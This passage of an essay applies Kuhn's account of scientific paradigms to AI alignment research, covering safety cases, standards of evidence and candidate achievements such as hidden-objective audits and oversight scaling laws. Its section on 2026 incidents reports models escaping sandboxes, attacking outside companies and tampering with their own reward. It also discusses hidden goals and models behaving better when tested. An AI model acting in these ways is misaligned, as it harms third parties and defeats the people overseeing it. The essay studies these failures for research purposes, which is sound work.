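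Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the first. They object that the second marginalizes work on present harms, and that the third excludes proposals for regulation and philosophical arguments about why a capable system might seek resources. They also quote definitions that put the whole field inside machine learning, including one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that calls AI safety an area of machine learning research. They think the choice of boundary influences what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments consult.

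They conclude that people who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones should work together more closely. Kuhn's late model gives a reason for caution, since specialties that try to stay unified may solve fewer puzzles. But the two arguments have different aims, and a less isolated field could prevent more harm even if it made slower progress on its puzzles.

A dispute about AI safety is not necessarily about alignment, which is narrower. Kuhn would also have expected some confusion, because he thought nobody can identify a new specialty until some time after it has formed. But if we count separate journals as evidence that a field is splitting off, and shared conferences only as evidence that the split is recent, then this defence leaves no present evidence that could count against the model.

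Wray's account is easier to test, and alignment fits it badly. Virologists had discovered a kind of thing that bacteriology could not accommodate, but the first alignment researchers had found nothing comparable in machine learning. They worried about systems that nobody had built. Emergent misalignment did surprise people, but it turned up only after the field had existed for years. Politi's account fits better. People who moved into alignment often agreed with their colleagues about how existing systems worked, but disagreed about which problems would matter and whether anyone could usefully study them yet.

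### The condition about mature parents

Even if alignment is splitting off from machine learning, Kuhn's account exempts it from a preparadigmatic period only if machine learning was already mature. Machine learning's maturity is contested, since its researchers work much like Kuhn's normal scientists but have no theory that explains their models' scores.

If machine learning does have a paradigm, alignment researchers can take its methods for granted, but those methods may not include what the new field most needs. Biochemists could rely on chemists' ways of checking an analysis because a substance extracted from a cell is still a chemical substance. Machine learning has no comparable way to check a system more capable than its overseers, because it usually scores models on tasks whose answers people know. Alignment researchers would therefore agree on how to train and test a model but would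 still have to work out what counts as a good result.

Alignment also descends from decision theory and philosophy, which makes the exemption even harder to claim. Agent foundations took its idea of a rational agent from decision theory, and many of the arguments for worrying about advanced AI came from philosophers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, as an example of work that no engineer would recognise as engineering. Decision theory has a mature mathematical core whose theorems researchers can take for granted, but philosophy as a whole has no shared paradigm to inherit. Kuhn knew that many sciences had come out of philosophy, but he did not exempt them for that reason, as his treatment of optics before Newton shows.

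The exemption is therefore more plausible for some groups than for others. Researchers who fine-tune language models to misbehave took nearly everything from machine learning except their measure of misalignment. If machine learning is mature, they may be founding a specialty much as biochemists did. Researchers in agent foundations inherited theorems about rational agents, but they are still looking for a definition of an agent that accepts correction, and neither parent field has one.

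## Choosing solvable problems when the need is urgent

Many alignment researchers chose the field because they think its central problem is urgent. Kuhn thought mature sciences progress quickly partly because their members don't have to choose problems based on urgency. This claim, the insulation thesis, appears in two places in his book.

In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn writes that a mature community rejects most problems it can't assume are solvable, calling them metaphysical, another discipline's concern, or too difficult to be worth the time. A paradigm can even "insulate" the community from socially important problems, because its members can't state those problems using the paradigm's concepts and instruments. Kuhn thinks such problems can be a distraction, as they were for Bacon's followers in the seventeenth century and still are in some social sciences.

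In the book's last chapter, Kuhn adds that scientists work almost entirely for an audience of colleagues. He suggests that even the most esoteric poet cares more than a scientist does about lay opinion of his work. Because colleagues share his standards, a scientist can finish one problem and start the next without worrying about what another school will say. Unlike engineers, many doctors and most theologians, he doesn't have to take on urgent problems regardless of whether he has the tools to solve them. Social scientists often defend their choice of a topic, such as racial discrimination or the business cycle, chiefly by its importance. Kuhn implies that natural scientists can be expected to solve problems faster.

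Kuhn admits that the insulation has never been complete. He allows that people may become scientists to be useful, and that science as a whole is sometimes useful. But he thinks someone working on a normal research problem is almost never doing anything useful at the time.

### Speed and importance

The thesis is plausible as a description of science, but Kuhn didn't measure how insulated different fields are or how fast they solve problems. Success may also lead to insulation, if people leave physicists alone because physicists already produce results. Kuhn urges readers to recognize that what they usually consider effects of progress are its causes, but his examples can't settle which view is right.

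Part of the thesis is true almost by definition, since a group that attempts only solvable problems will solve more problems. Suppose that 100 researchers working on solvable problems solve 60 in a year, while 100 working on urgent ones solve 3. The first group solves problems 20 times as fast. But if each urgent solution is worth as much as 30 of the others, the second group's work is worth 90 of those solutions, compared with the first group's 60.

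Some people go further and advise a field with an urgent problem to start with soluble ones. That advice depends on whether the easier work will help with the urgent problem in time. Suppose that researchers who attack the urgent problem directly have a 2 per cent chance of solving it each year. They could instead spend five years on easier problems and then attack it with better tools. Their chances of solving it before a deadline are:

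| Plan | Ten years available | Six years available |
|---|---|---|
| Attack it directly throughout | 18% | 11% |
| Five years on easier problems, which raise the yearly chance to 10% | 41% | 10% |
| Five years on easier problems, which raise the yearly chance to 3% | 14% | 3% |

The detour is worth taking only if the tools help a lot and there is enough time left to use them.

Kuhn's scientists also have a paradigm, so they can judge which problems are solvable and how the answers will fit together. Researchers in a field without one can still find easy problems, but they have less reason to expect the answers to fit together.

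### Medicine, technology and law

Kuhn says that a field's journals and societies usually appear with its first paradigm, but he exempts medicine, technology and law. That exemption fits his contrast between scientists and engineers. People need doctors whether or not doctors agree on a theory of disease, so the existence of a medical school is poor evidence that they agree.

Angelou quotes that rule in her paper on AI safety but leaves out the exemption. She counts the field's lack of its own journals, regular conferences and professorships among the difficulties of its preparadigmatic stage. But AI safety, like medicine, exists to prevent harm. If the exemption therefore applies, their absence is weak evidence that the field has no paradigm. Her other evidence, such as researchers' disagreement over basic concepts, doesn't depend on the rule.

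The exemption is narrow, since Kuhn does not claim that a field serving an outside need can never have a paradigm.

### Research with a use in mind

Louis Pasteur worked on urgent practical problems and helped to found a new science, microbiology, in the process. He is the model case in a 1997 book by Donald Stokes, an American political scientist. According to Brookings' *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the publisher's summary, Stokes was arguing against Vannevar Bush, whose influential report to the US government had treated basic and applied research as opposites. Stokes thought a project could aim at fundamental understanding, at practical use, or at both. Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP* gives his examples:

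- Niels Bohr wanted to understand nature and had no particular use in mind.
- Thomas Edison wanted to solve practical problems.
- Pasteur wanted both, and Stokes called his kind of work "use-inspired basic research".

Pasteur's research became more fundamental as his problems became more practical. Someone who wants to stop wine from spoiling, for instance, has to find out what spoils it. An essay also titled *Pasteur's Quadrant* adds the example of the transistor, which came out of research that moved quickly back and forth between basic and applied questions.

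These cases count against the idea that scientists should put usefulness aside, but they don't directly contradict Kuhn. He claimed that scientists need not choose urgent problems, not that urgent problems never become puzzles. But Pasteur is famous because he succeeded, and many doctors before him attacked urgent diseases without adequate tools and failed. It is also easy for a field to claim that its work belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, notes that learning researchers often use the category to suggest that most of their work belongs there, and argues that Stokes's own view was broader.

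Pasteur also had the advantage of knowing when he had succeeded. In 1881 he vaccinated some sheep against anthrax, then infected them along with unvaccinated ones, and only the vaccinated sheep survived. Nobody can safely run the equivalent trial on an AI system more capable than its overseers.

Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, who developed Kuhn's ideas in Germany in the 1970s, thought that the stage at which outside goals enter a science matters. They called their thesis "finalization", from the Latin *finis*, meaning purpose. *Finalization in Science* (2011), a collection of essays, explains that some sciences reach a "closed theory", one so nearly complete that small changes no longer improve it. At that stage, society may appropriately direct further research. For example, aircraft makers can ask for a quieter wing, and researchers can develop the established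 theory of airflow towards that goal.

The thesis caused a long and often bitter debate. One objection was that its supporters had not shown any interesting theory to be complete in this sense. According to Czerniak (2013), in *Gernota Böhmego idea końca ery baconiańskiej*, Böhme later changed his mind about much of it. He came to criticise the belief, which goes back to Bacon, that the growth of science and general welfare are closely linked.

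The finalization thesis implies that outside goals have been steering alignment too early, because alignment has no closed theory. But machine learning fits neither this thesis nor Kuhn's well. DARPA and the technology companies chose most of its tasks when it had little theory, and it still advanced very fast. Its researchers could score their results, though, which suggests that outside goals do little harm when people can check whether the work meets them, something alignment researchers often can't do.

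### Tractable problems in alignment

*Pragmatic AI Safety* argues for choosing problems that many people can work on now, because machine learning is advancing quickly and preparadigmatic research cannot easily absorb many newcomers. It therefore proposes following precedents that have worked in machine learning, avoiding research that also makes AI systems more capable, and studying the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself. This approach is meant to complement others.

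Supporters of this kind of work point out that many fields advance through small improvements that combine well. Better training data, for example, usually helps whatever else a developer changes. Critics often reply that a field advances this way only after it has solved its central problem. But people can't always tell when that has happened, and many researchers didn't recognise that deep learning had solved its field's central problem. It can therefore be reasonable to bet on existing methods before anyone knows whether they are enough.

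Researchers may choose whatever problems they can measure. They used tiny changes to images as a solvable substitute for security against real attackers, and progress on it transferred poorly. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its experiment with automated researchers. The faults the agents worked on were narrower than those of production models, and some faults may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists, so a programme that starts from benchmarks would miss them however well it does.

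Working on harder problems has its own risk, though. Someone might spend ten years defining an agent that accepts correction, then find that the definition doesn't fit the systems developers have built.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with preparadigmatic science is overrated and that complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme, is a better model. His main reason is that AI safety aims to produce a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared framework may disagree about what counts as progress, but he thinks people in AI safety largely agree on the goal and are confused about how to reach it. He also expects theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with few elegant laws. Researchers would then do much of their work with a broad understanding of what was happening, before they knew the exact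 mechanisms.

Kwa is right that engineers choose problems differently, working on whatever stands between the project and its goal, however dull or difficult. But he probably overstates how much alignment researchers agree on the goal, since they disagree about what counts as misaligned and how capable an aligned system has to be. Apollo's engineers also had Newton's mechanics, and everyone would know whether the astronauts had come back. Kwa himself thinks Kuhn's ideas fit interpretability better than the rest of alignment, and that they will become more useful as researchers learn to measure things like agency and misalignment.

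*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, a method borrowed from engineering, for the most capable AI systems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Makers of other dangerous technologies have long used such arguments. If a safety case needs three independent claims, which reviewers consider 99, 95 and 60 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 56 per cent. Making the first claim certain would raise this only to 57 per cent, but raising the third to 70 per cent would bring it to 66 per cent. Working on the weakest claim can therefore improve the overall chance more, even if the first claim would be much easier to improve.

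### How the incidents of 2026 redirected work

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, though Claude had been told it was not.

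OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next. It stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about alignment. When OpenAI moved work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research. It also began to monitor much more of its training and testing, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

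The attack was one reason for this. Another was that OpenAI suspected Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing down one of its models because of such concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

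Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. It also built programs that block a model's action if the model seems to be trying to escape. Earlier, as part of an effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Also in April, it stopped all changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for roughly a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments.

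Most of this was engineering. Neither company's August report gives the number of alignment researchers who changed projects. Anthropic did, however, run an experiment on one question the incidents raised. It suspected that models had learned to take harmful actions partly by cheating on flawed training tasks, so researchers trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible, then put it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

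Kuhn thought outside conditions could turn a mere anomaly into an acute crisis, as the need for a better calendar had done in astronomy. Anthropic had already described both of the faults it blames for its incidents: recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. The incidents made these faults urgent and also produced some tractable problems by giving researchers real examples to imitate and vary.

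Researchers who prepare for the last incident may miss the next one. Anthropic admits in a later assessment that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules. Such a test would probably have helped before July, but it may be of little use in finding a fault that nobody has seen yet.

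Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress also pressed Anthropic for answers, in a letter pointing out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Kuhn believed that one of the strongest unwritten rules of science forbids appeals to heads of state or the public on scientific matters. The letter doesn't quite break that rule, because it concerns what a company did, not whether a theory is true. But people who have to answer such letters are much less insulated from outside demands than Kuhn's scientists.

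### Evidence that something will not happen

These incidents also raise the question of what researchers should accept as a solution. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that alignment needs different standards of evidence from the rest of AI, for two reasons. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers must show that it won't do something, even when somebody tries to make it. Most AI researchers also care about average performance, while alignment researchers care about the worst case. A study can meet one standard and fail the other, for instance by looking for dangerous behaviour but reporting only how often it occurs on average.

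Establishing that a failure is absent takes many tests. If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, researchers need enough passes to bring this probability down to 0.05, which takes about 3/p tests. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to confirm directly.

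Aircraft designers can argue for such a figure from what they know about how parts fail. Alignment researchers have no comparable records and no complete list of the ways a system can fail, and the systems keep changing. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

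For these reasons *Epistemic Norms* takes only a general principle from aviation, that evidence should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. It proposes a code under which researchers would publish their failures and arrange at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim. Its small pilot study suggests that the field is far from meeting this standard. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Those four were about attacking models or making them robust, while the other six were about interpretability or learning from human feedback.

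Stricter standards would slow research and put whoever adopted them first at a disadvantage. Because the code is meant to let funders, oversight bodies and affected communities inspect safety claims, a researcher who followed it would also have to convince people who don't share her training.

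## What kind of achievement could end the preparadigmatic period

A researcher can seek acceptance from rival schools by explaining her approach to them or by solving a problem they already care about. Two alignment researchers, both citing Kuhn, disagree about which of these produces a paradigm.

### Explaining a frame or solving a problem

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, the independent researcher John Wentworth (2021) tells newcomers that the field lacks the right "frames" as well as the answers. A frame is roughly a view of what the key problems are, which tools suit them and what people can safely ignore. Because researchers share no frame, he advises newcomers that they will have to spend a lot of effort explaining their own, including the intuitions behind it and the results they expect. He considers this discussion a necessary step towards a paradigm.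 Explaining a frame also helps newcomers get funding, because grant-makers want evidence that applicants understand the problem and have a strategy.

Thomas Kwa thinks this is misguided. On his reading of Kuhn, someone does research that rival groups recognise as impressive, which shows that part of her frame is correct. The groups don't talk until they agree on a weighted average of their frames. Kwa therefore advises researchers to find out which problems other groups think are important and work on those with their own frames. He names five researchers with very different approaches, including Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, and suggests solving problems that all of their groups would recognise.

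Wentworth and Kwa disagree less than it seems. Wentworth also tells newcomers to ask themselves what the field's most important problems are and how they plan to solve them, as Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs. Kwa accepts that a researcher must first develop her frame by solving some problems with it. The main difference is that Wentworth would have a newcomer use her own model of the field to judge which problems are important, while Kwa would have her ask her rivals.

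Kuhn's text mostly supports Kwa. Wentworth quotes the passage about writers on optics before Newton, who each rebuilt the field from its foundations. But Kuhn was describing an immature field, not explaining how one matures, and centuries of such writing had not produced agreement. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he says that explaining the Leyden jar was the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. A first paradigm therefore needs a few such successes rather than a complete theory.

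The same chapter supports Wentworth in two ways. First, Kuhn says that all the rival schools of optics contributed concepts, observations and techniques that Newton later used, so their work was not wasted. Second, a problem may become acute only after one school has pursued its own frame for a while. The Leyden jar, for example, came from the school that thought electricity was a fluid. Nobody could have named it as an important problem in 1740, because nobody had built one, and someone who followed Kwa's advice that year would have heard about friction, attraction and conduction instead.

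Wentworth's own example of a successful frame suggests that results matter more than explanations. *Shared frames are capital investments in coordination* argues that shared frames help people work together, and illustrates this with Claude Shannon's information theory. Before Shannon, engineers designing a long-distance phone line had to decide how much to worry about crosstalk, the interference between calls. Shannon proved in 1948 that a line with bandwidth B, signal power S and random noise of power N can carry at most

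C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second with as few errors as one likes. If the bandwidth is 3,000 hertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 29,900 bits a second. Suppose that crosstalk behaves like random noise and doubles the total. The limit falls to about 26,900, a loss of 10 per cent. Engineers who disagreed about how much crosstalk mattered could now calculate the answer, and Shannon's proofs gave them a reason to trust it. The frame without the theorem would have been much less persuasive.

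### Kuhn's refusal to prescribe

In *Reflections on my Critics*, his 1970 reply in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, Kuhn says he has no method for turning what he calls a proto-science into a science, and doubts that one exists. His examples of proto-sciences include chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century. People in such fields reach testable conclusions, but the fields develop more like philosophy or the arts, through constant criticism and attempts at a fresh start.

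Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, had suggested that some social scientists took Kuhn's book to mean that they should first legislate agreement on fundamentals and then turn to solving puzzles. Kuhn replies that anyone who thinks this has badly misunderstood him. He writes that maturity "comes most surely to those who know how to wait".

That is unwelcome advice for people who think they have little time. But Kuhn also calls the transition worth struggling for. He thinks people in a proto-science should keep criticising theories and proposing alternatives, the strategy that Karl Popper, his main opponent in the collection, wanted all scientists to follow. Kuhn only denies that this strategy will produce steady progress like that of physics. Wentworth's call for new frames therefore suits a proto-science well, even if Kuhn gives little support to Wentworth's view of how a paradigm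 forms.

### Building a paradigm on purpose

Some alignment researchers have tried to do more than wait. Berg (2022), in *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, offers a framework for the whole field of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. It consists of five questions:

1. What learning algorithms will AGI use?
2. What bad outcomes could they lead to?
3. What forms of control would make those outcomes less likely?
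4. How can people get those controls put into practice?
5. How long is there before AGI arrives?

Berg hopes the framework will organise individual researchers' efforts and help them communicate. Wentworth asked how Berg could be sure that narrowing the subject this way would yield information the field needs. A theory that applies to any powerful optimiser, for instance, might not depend on the learning algorithm. Berg answered that every approach he had come across relied on these questions in some form, and that he had claimed only that more specific knowledge was probably necessary.

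Even if Berg is right, his list contains no solved problem for anyone to copy. Two schools could accept all five questions and give incompatible answers. They might still use the list to find where they disagree, which would help anyone looking for a problem that both consider acute.

*Disagreements about alignment* proposes that researchers build consensus on foundations deliberately, by stating their assumptions more clearly, summarising and attacking each other's frameworks, and holding conferences on the foundations. These activities could expose mistakes and save people from repeating failed work. But if Kuhn is right, agreement on foundations follows a successful achievement, so a conference is unlikely to produce that agreement.

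Researchers can also keep working on foundations out of habit. One alignment researcher, commenting on Berg's posts, complained that several funders had said they wanted to support preparadigmatic research, which gives the people they fund a reason never to leave that stage. The commenter also thought that forum readers rewarded posts about new paradigms more than posts that picked one and used it to design something. This is one person's impression, without figures, but it is a reasonable worry about advising researchers to explain their frame to grant-makers.

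### What the achievement would have to be like

Although Kuhn wouldn't say how to reach maturity, he did describe it. In his reply to his critics, he gives four conditions for a mature field:

- Its researchers make concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena.
- For some interesting part of that range, they succeed consistently. Ptolemy's followers always predicted the positions of planets within known limits of error. Astrologers were sometimes right, but apart from a few cases such as the tides they couldn't say beforehand which predictions would succeed.
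- A theory justifies their techniques, explains why these have only limited success, and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving the techniques is difficult enough to demand great talent.

A first paradigm only has to promise all this. Together with what Kuhn says about how paradigms win support, the conditions suggest a specification for alignment, though he never wrote one:

- The problem is acute for several schools. They may have recognised it already, or the result may force them to take it seriously.
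- Everyone can check the solution, including people who reject the frame behind it.
- The solution is open-ended. It leaves difficult problems and gives some idea of how to approach them.
- Newcomers can learn it as an exemplar.

These requirements are hard to meet together because solutions to the most acute problems are often the hardest to check. Research on tiny changes to images did well on the last three requirements, but many people doubted that the problem was important. Several schools care about the off-switch problem but don't agree on what would solve it.

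### Finding hidden objectives

One candidate is a method that reliably finds hidden objectives in blind tests. Several schools should care about such a method. Agent foundations researchers worry about systems that pursue goals their programmers didn't choose, assistance games researchers study how to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and prosaic alignment researchers need to check the models they train.

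The results closest to such an achievement are the blind audit at Anthropic and the AuditBench benchmark, on which an AI agent with its best tool succeeded 58 per cent of the time. Both have known answers, and a newcomer can plant a new fault in a model and try to find it.

But that is far from consistent success. The score also doesn't measure false alarms, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a fault. Suppose ten models in 1,000 have a hidden objective. If a method finds nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, it will produce about 50 false alarms, and only about 15 per cent of the models it flags will have a hidden objective.

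A more convincing test would let each school plant objectives in models in its own way, mix those models with unmodified ones, and withhold the answers until the auditors had finished. Auditors would have to report when they found nothing. If one method repeatedly did best, rival schools could hardly dismiss it as suited only to its inventors' models.

Such a contest would still leave out objectives that nobody planted, because there is no answer key for them. Auditors could partly make up for this by predicting what a model will do in untested situations and letting others check. They would also need a theory of why their method works to tell whether it would work on a model that is better at hiding its aims.

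### Predicting when oversight fails

A law that predicts how oversight fails as capability grows would bear more directly on what the schools disagree about. Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed a framework for such a law in 2025. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and give both players ratings like those of chess players. If the system is D points ahead, the overseer wins with probability

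P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The overseer wins 50 per cent of the time if the ratings are equal, 24 per cent if it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent if it is 400 behind. Engels and colleagues then estimate how a player's rating in the game depends on its general capability, assuming the relationship is roughly linear between a lower and an upper limit.

If the overseer's line has a shallower slope than the system's, oversight becomes less effective as both improve, even if developers keep the overseer's general capability a fixed distance behind the system's. Suppose that a system gains one point in the game for every point of general capability, an overseer gains only half a point, and the two start with equal ratings in the game. When both have become 400 points more capable, the system will be 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning will have fallen from 50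 to 24 per cent. After both gain another 400 points of general capability, it will be 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues applied the framework to four games. They also analysed chains of overseers, in which each trusted model helps to check a stronger one. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general capability, this method would succeed about half the time in a debate but only about a tenth of the time when the overseer had to find malicious code.

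This is an attractive candidate because rival schools expect different curves. Soares, who expects abilities to outpace alignment in generally capable systems, should predict a sharp bend somewhere. Many prosaic alignment researchers hope for a gradual decline that gives them time to react. Someone could publish predictions for models that don't exist yet, and other groups could measure the results later. A sample of 100 games could be enough, since a success rate of 24 per cent would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 9 per cent.

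The framework has not yet made enough successful predictions to count as a law, and no theory explains why the lines should stay straight. The games also have known winners, whereas people may be unable to tell whether they have successfully overseen a very capable system. Chen and colleagues' trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for a slightly more capable model, is closer to real supervision, but a single pair of models can't show a trend.

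### A theory of agents that makes predictions

The most ambitious candidate is a formal theory of agents that predicts how trained networks behave. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a model of its environment, and that people can recover that model from the agent's choices.

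Suppose that a door opens 70 per cent of the time when an agent pushes it. An experimenter asks the agent to push the door ten times, and lets it choose whether its goal is for the door to open more than k times or at most k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 6 or less, and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. From where the agent switches, the experimenter can infer that it expects the door to open about seven times in ten, even without seeing inside the agent.

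This result meets much of the specification. Anyone can check the proof, a student can apply the method to another environment, and it connects an abstract definition of competence to something measurable.

But it shows what an agent expects to happen, and alignment researchers mostly want to know what the agent will try to bring about. The theorem doesn't cover how training produces one goal instead of another, or whether the agent will accept correction. It also assumes much simpler circumstances than a language model's, in which the agent can observe the whole state of its environment.

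Emergent misalignment would be a good test of a more complete theory. The theory would predict how often a model fine-tuned on a given set of bad medical advice will misbehave on other subjects. Li and colleagues found that misbehaviour tends to decline as questions get further from the training data, which gives theorists a regularity to explain. If a theory from agent foundations predicted new cases better than that rule of thumb, researchers who now ignore agent foundations would have a reason to learn it.

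### If the decisive test comes too late

Soares has an objection that applies to all three candidates. No laboratory test has really reproduced the situation of a system that can develop technology by itself and could overpower the people overseeing it. He compares such tests to making a man mock dictator of a town, where the residents can still remove him, to find out whether he would abuse his power as dictator of a country.

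Soares's other comparison is with Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for two centuries but fails at very high speeds. At the earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, a clock runs slow by only about five parts in a billion, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light it runs at less than half its normal rate. The early warnings were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares doubts that people will get a new theory of AI right on the first attempt that matters.

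This is a serious objection to relying on a paradigm for safety, but it doesn't show that alignment can't have one. Newton's mechanics was a paradigm despite its limits, and Kuhn never required a paradigm to be true everywhere. Astronomers could tolerate a wrong prediction about the moon for sixty years because the error didn't kill anyone. Alignment researchers might have a productive normal science and still find that its first major anomaly does too much harm to tolerate.

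The objection also gives us a reason to prefer some achievements over others. Kuhn's third condition, that a theory should explain its own limited success, becomes much more important when a failure could be irreversible. A law of oversight that came with good reasons for where it stops applying would be more useful than a more accurate law that lacked them.

Soares describes evidence that would impress him more than present tests do. Several teams might show that they understood existing systems by writing programs by hand that do part of what trained networks do, or by predicting strange failures before anyone observed them. Rival schools could check both the programs and the predictions. However, he warns that understanding AI well enough to align it would probably make it more capable first. An achievement could therefore meet every part of the specification and still increase the danger.

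### One paradigm or several

Adam Shimi objects to the search for a single paradigm for alignment. He thinks alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem, whereas physicists study a phenomenon and computer scientists may study an abstraction, such as computation. He therefore proposes separate paradigms for what "AIs" means and what "well-behaved" means. A reader pointed out that this plan was itself an attempt to make the field paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed.

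The history of computing shows how several approaches can coexist. In the 1930s, Alan Turing defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, while Alonzo Church used a system of functions. Mathematicians proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations, so people could use whichever was more convenient. Similarly, a theorem that translated agent foundations' conditions for accepting correction into the terms of assistance games could unite the two schools without either replacing the other.

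Shimi's objection therefore changes how widely an achievement has to be accepted. Groups that divide the work can each have their own exemplar, as different kinds of physicist do. They need a common achievement only where they give incompatible answers to the same question. Alignment researchers give such answers when they disagree about whether success with present systems is evidence about much more capable ones. A better method of finding hidden objectives looks easier to achieve, but a tested law of oversight would do more to settle that disagreement.
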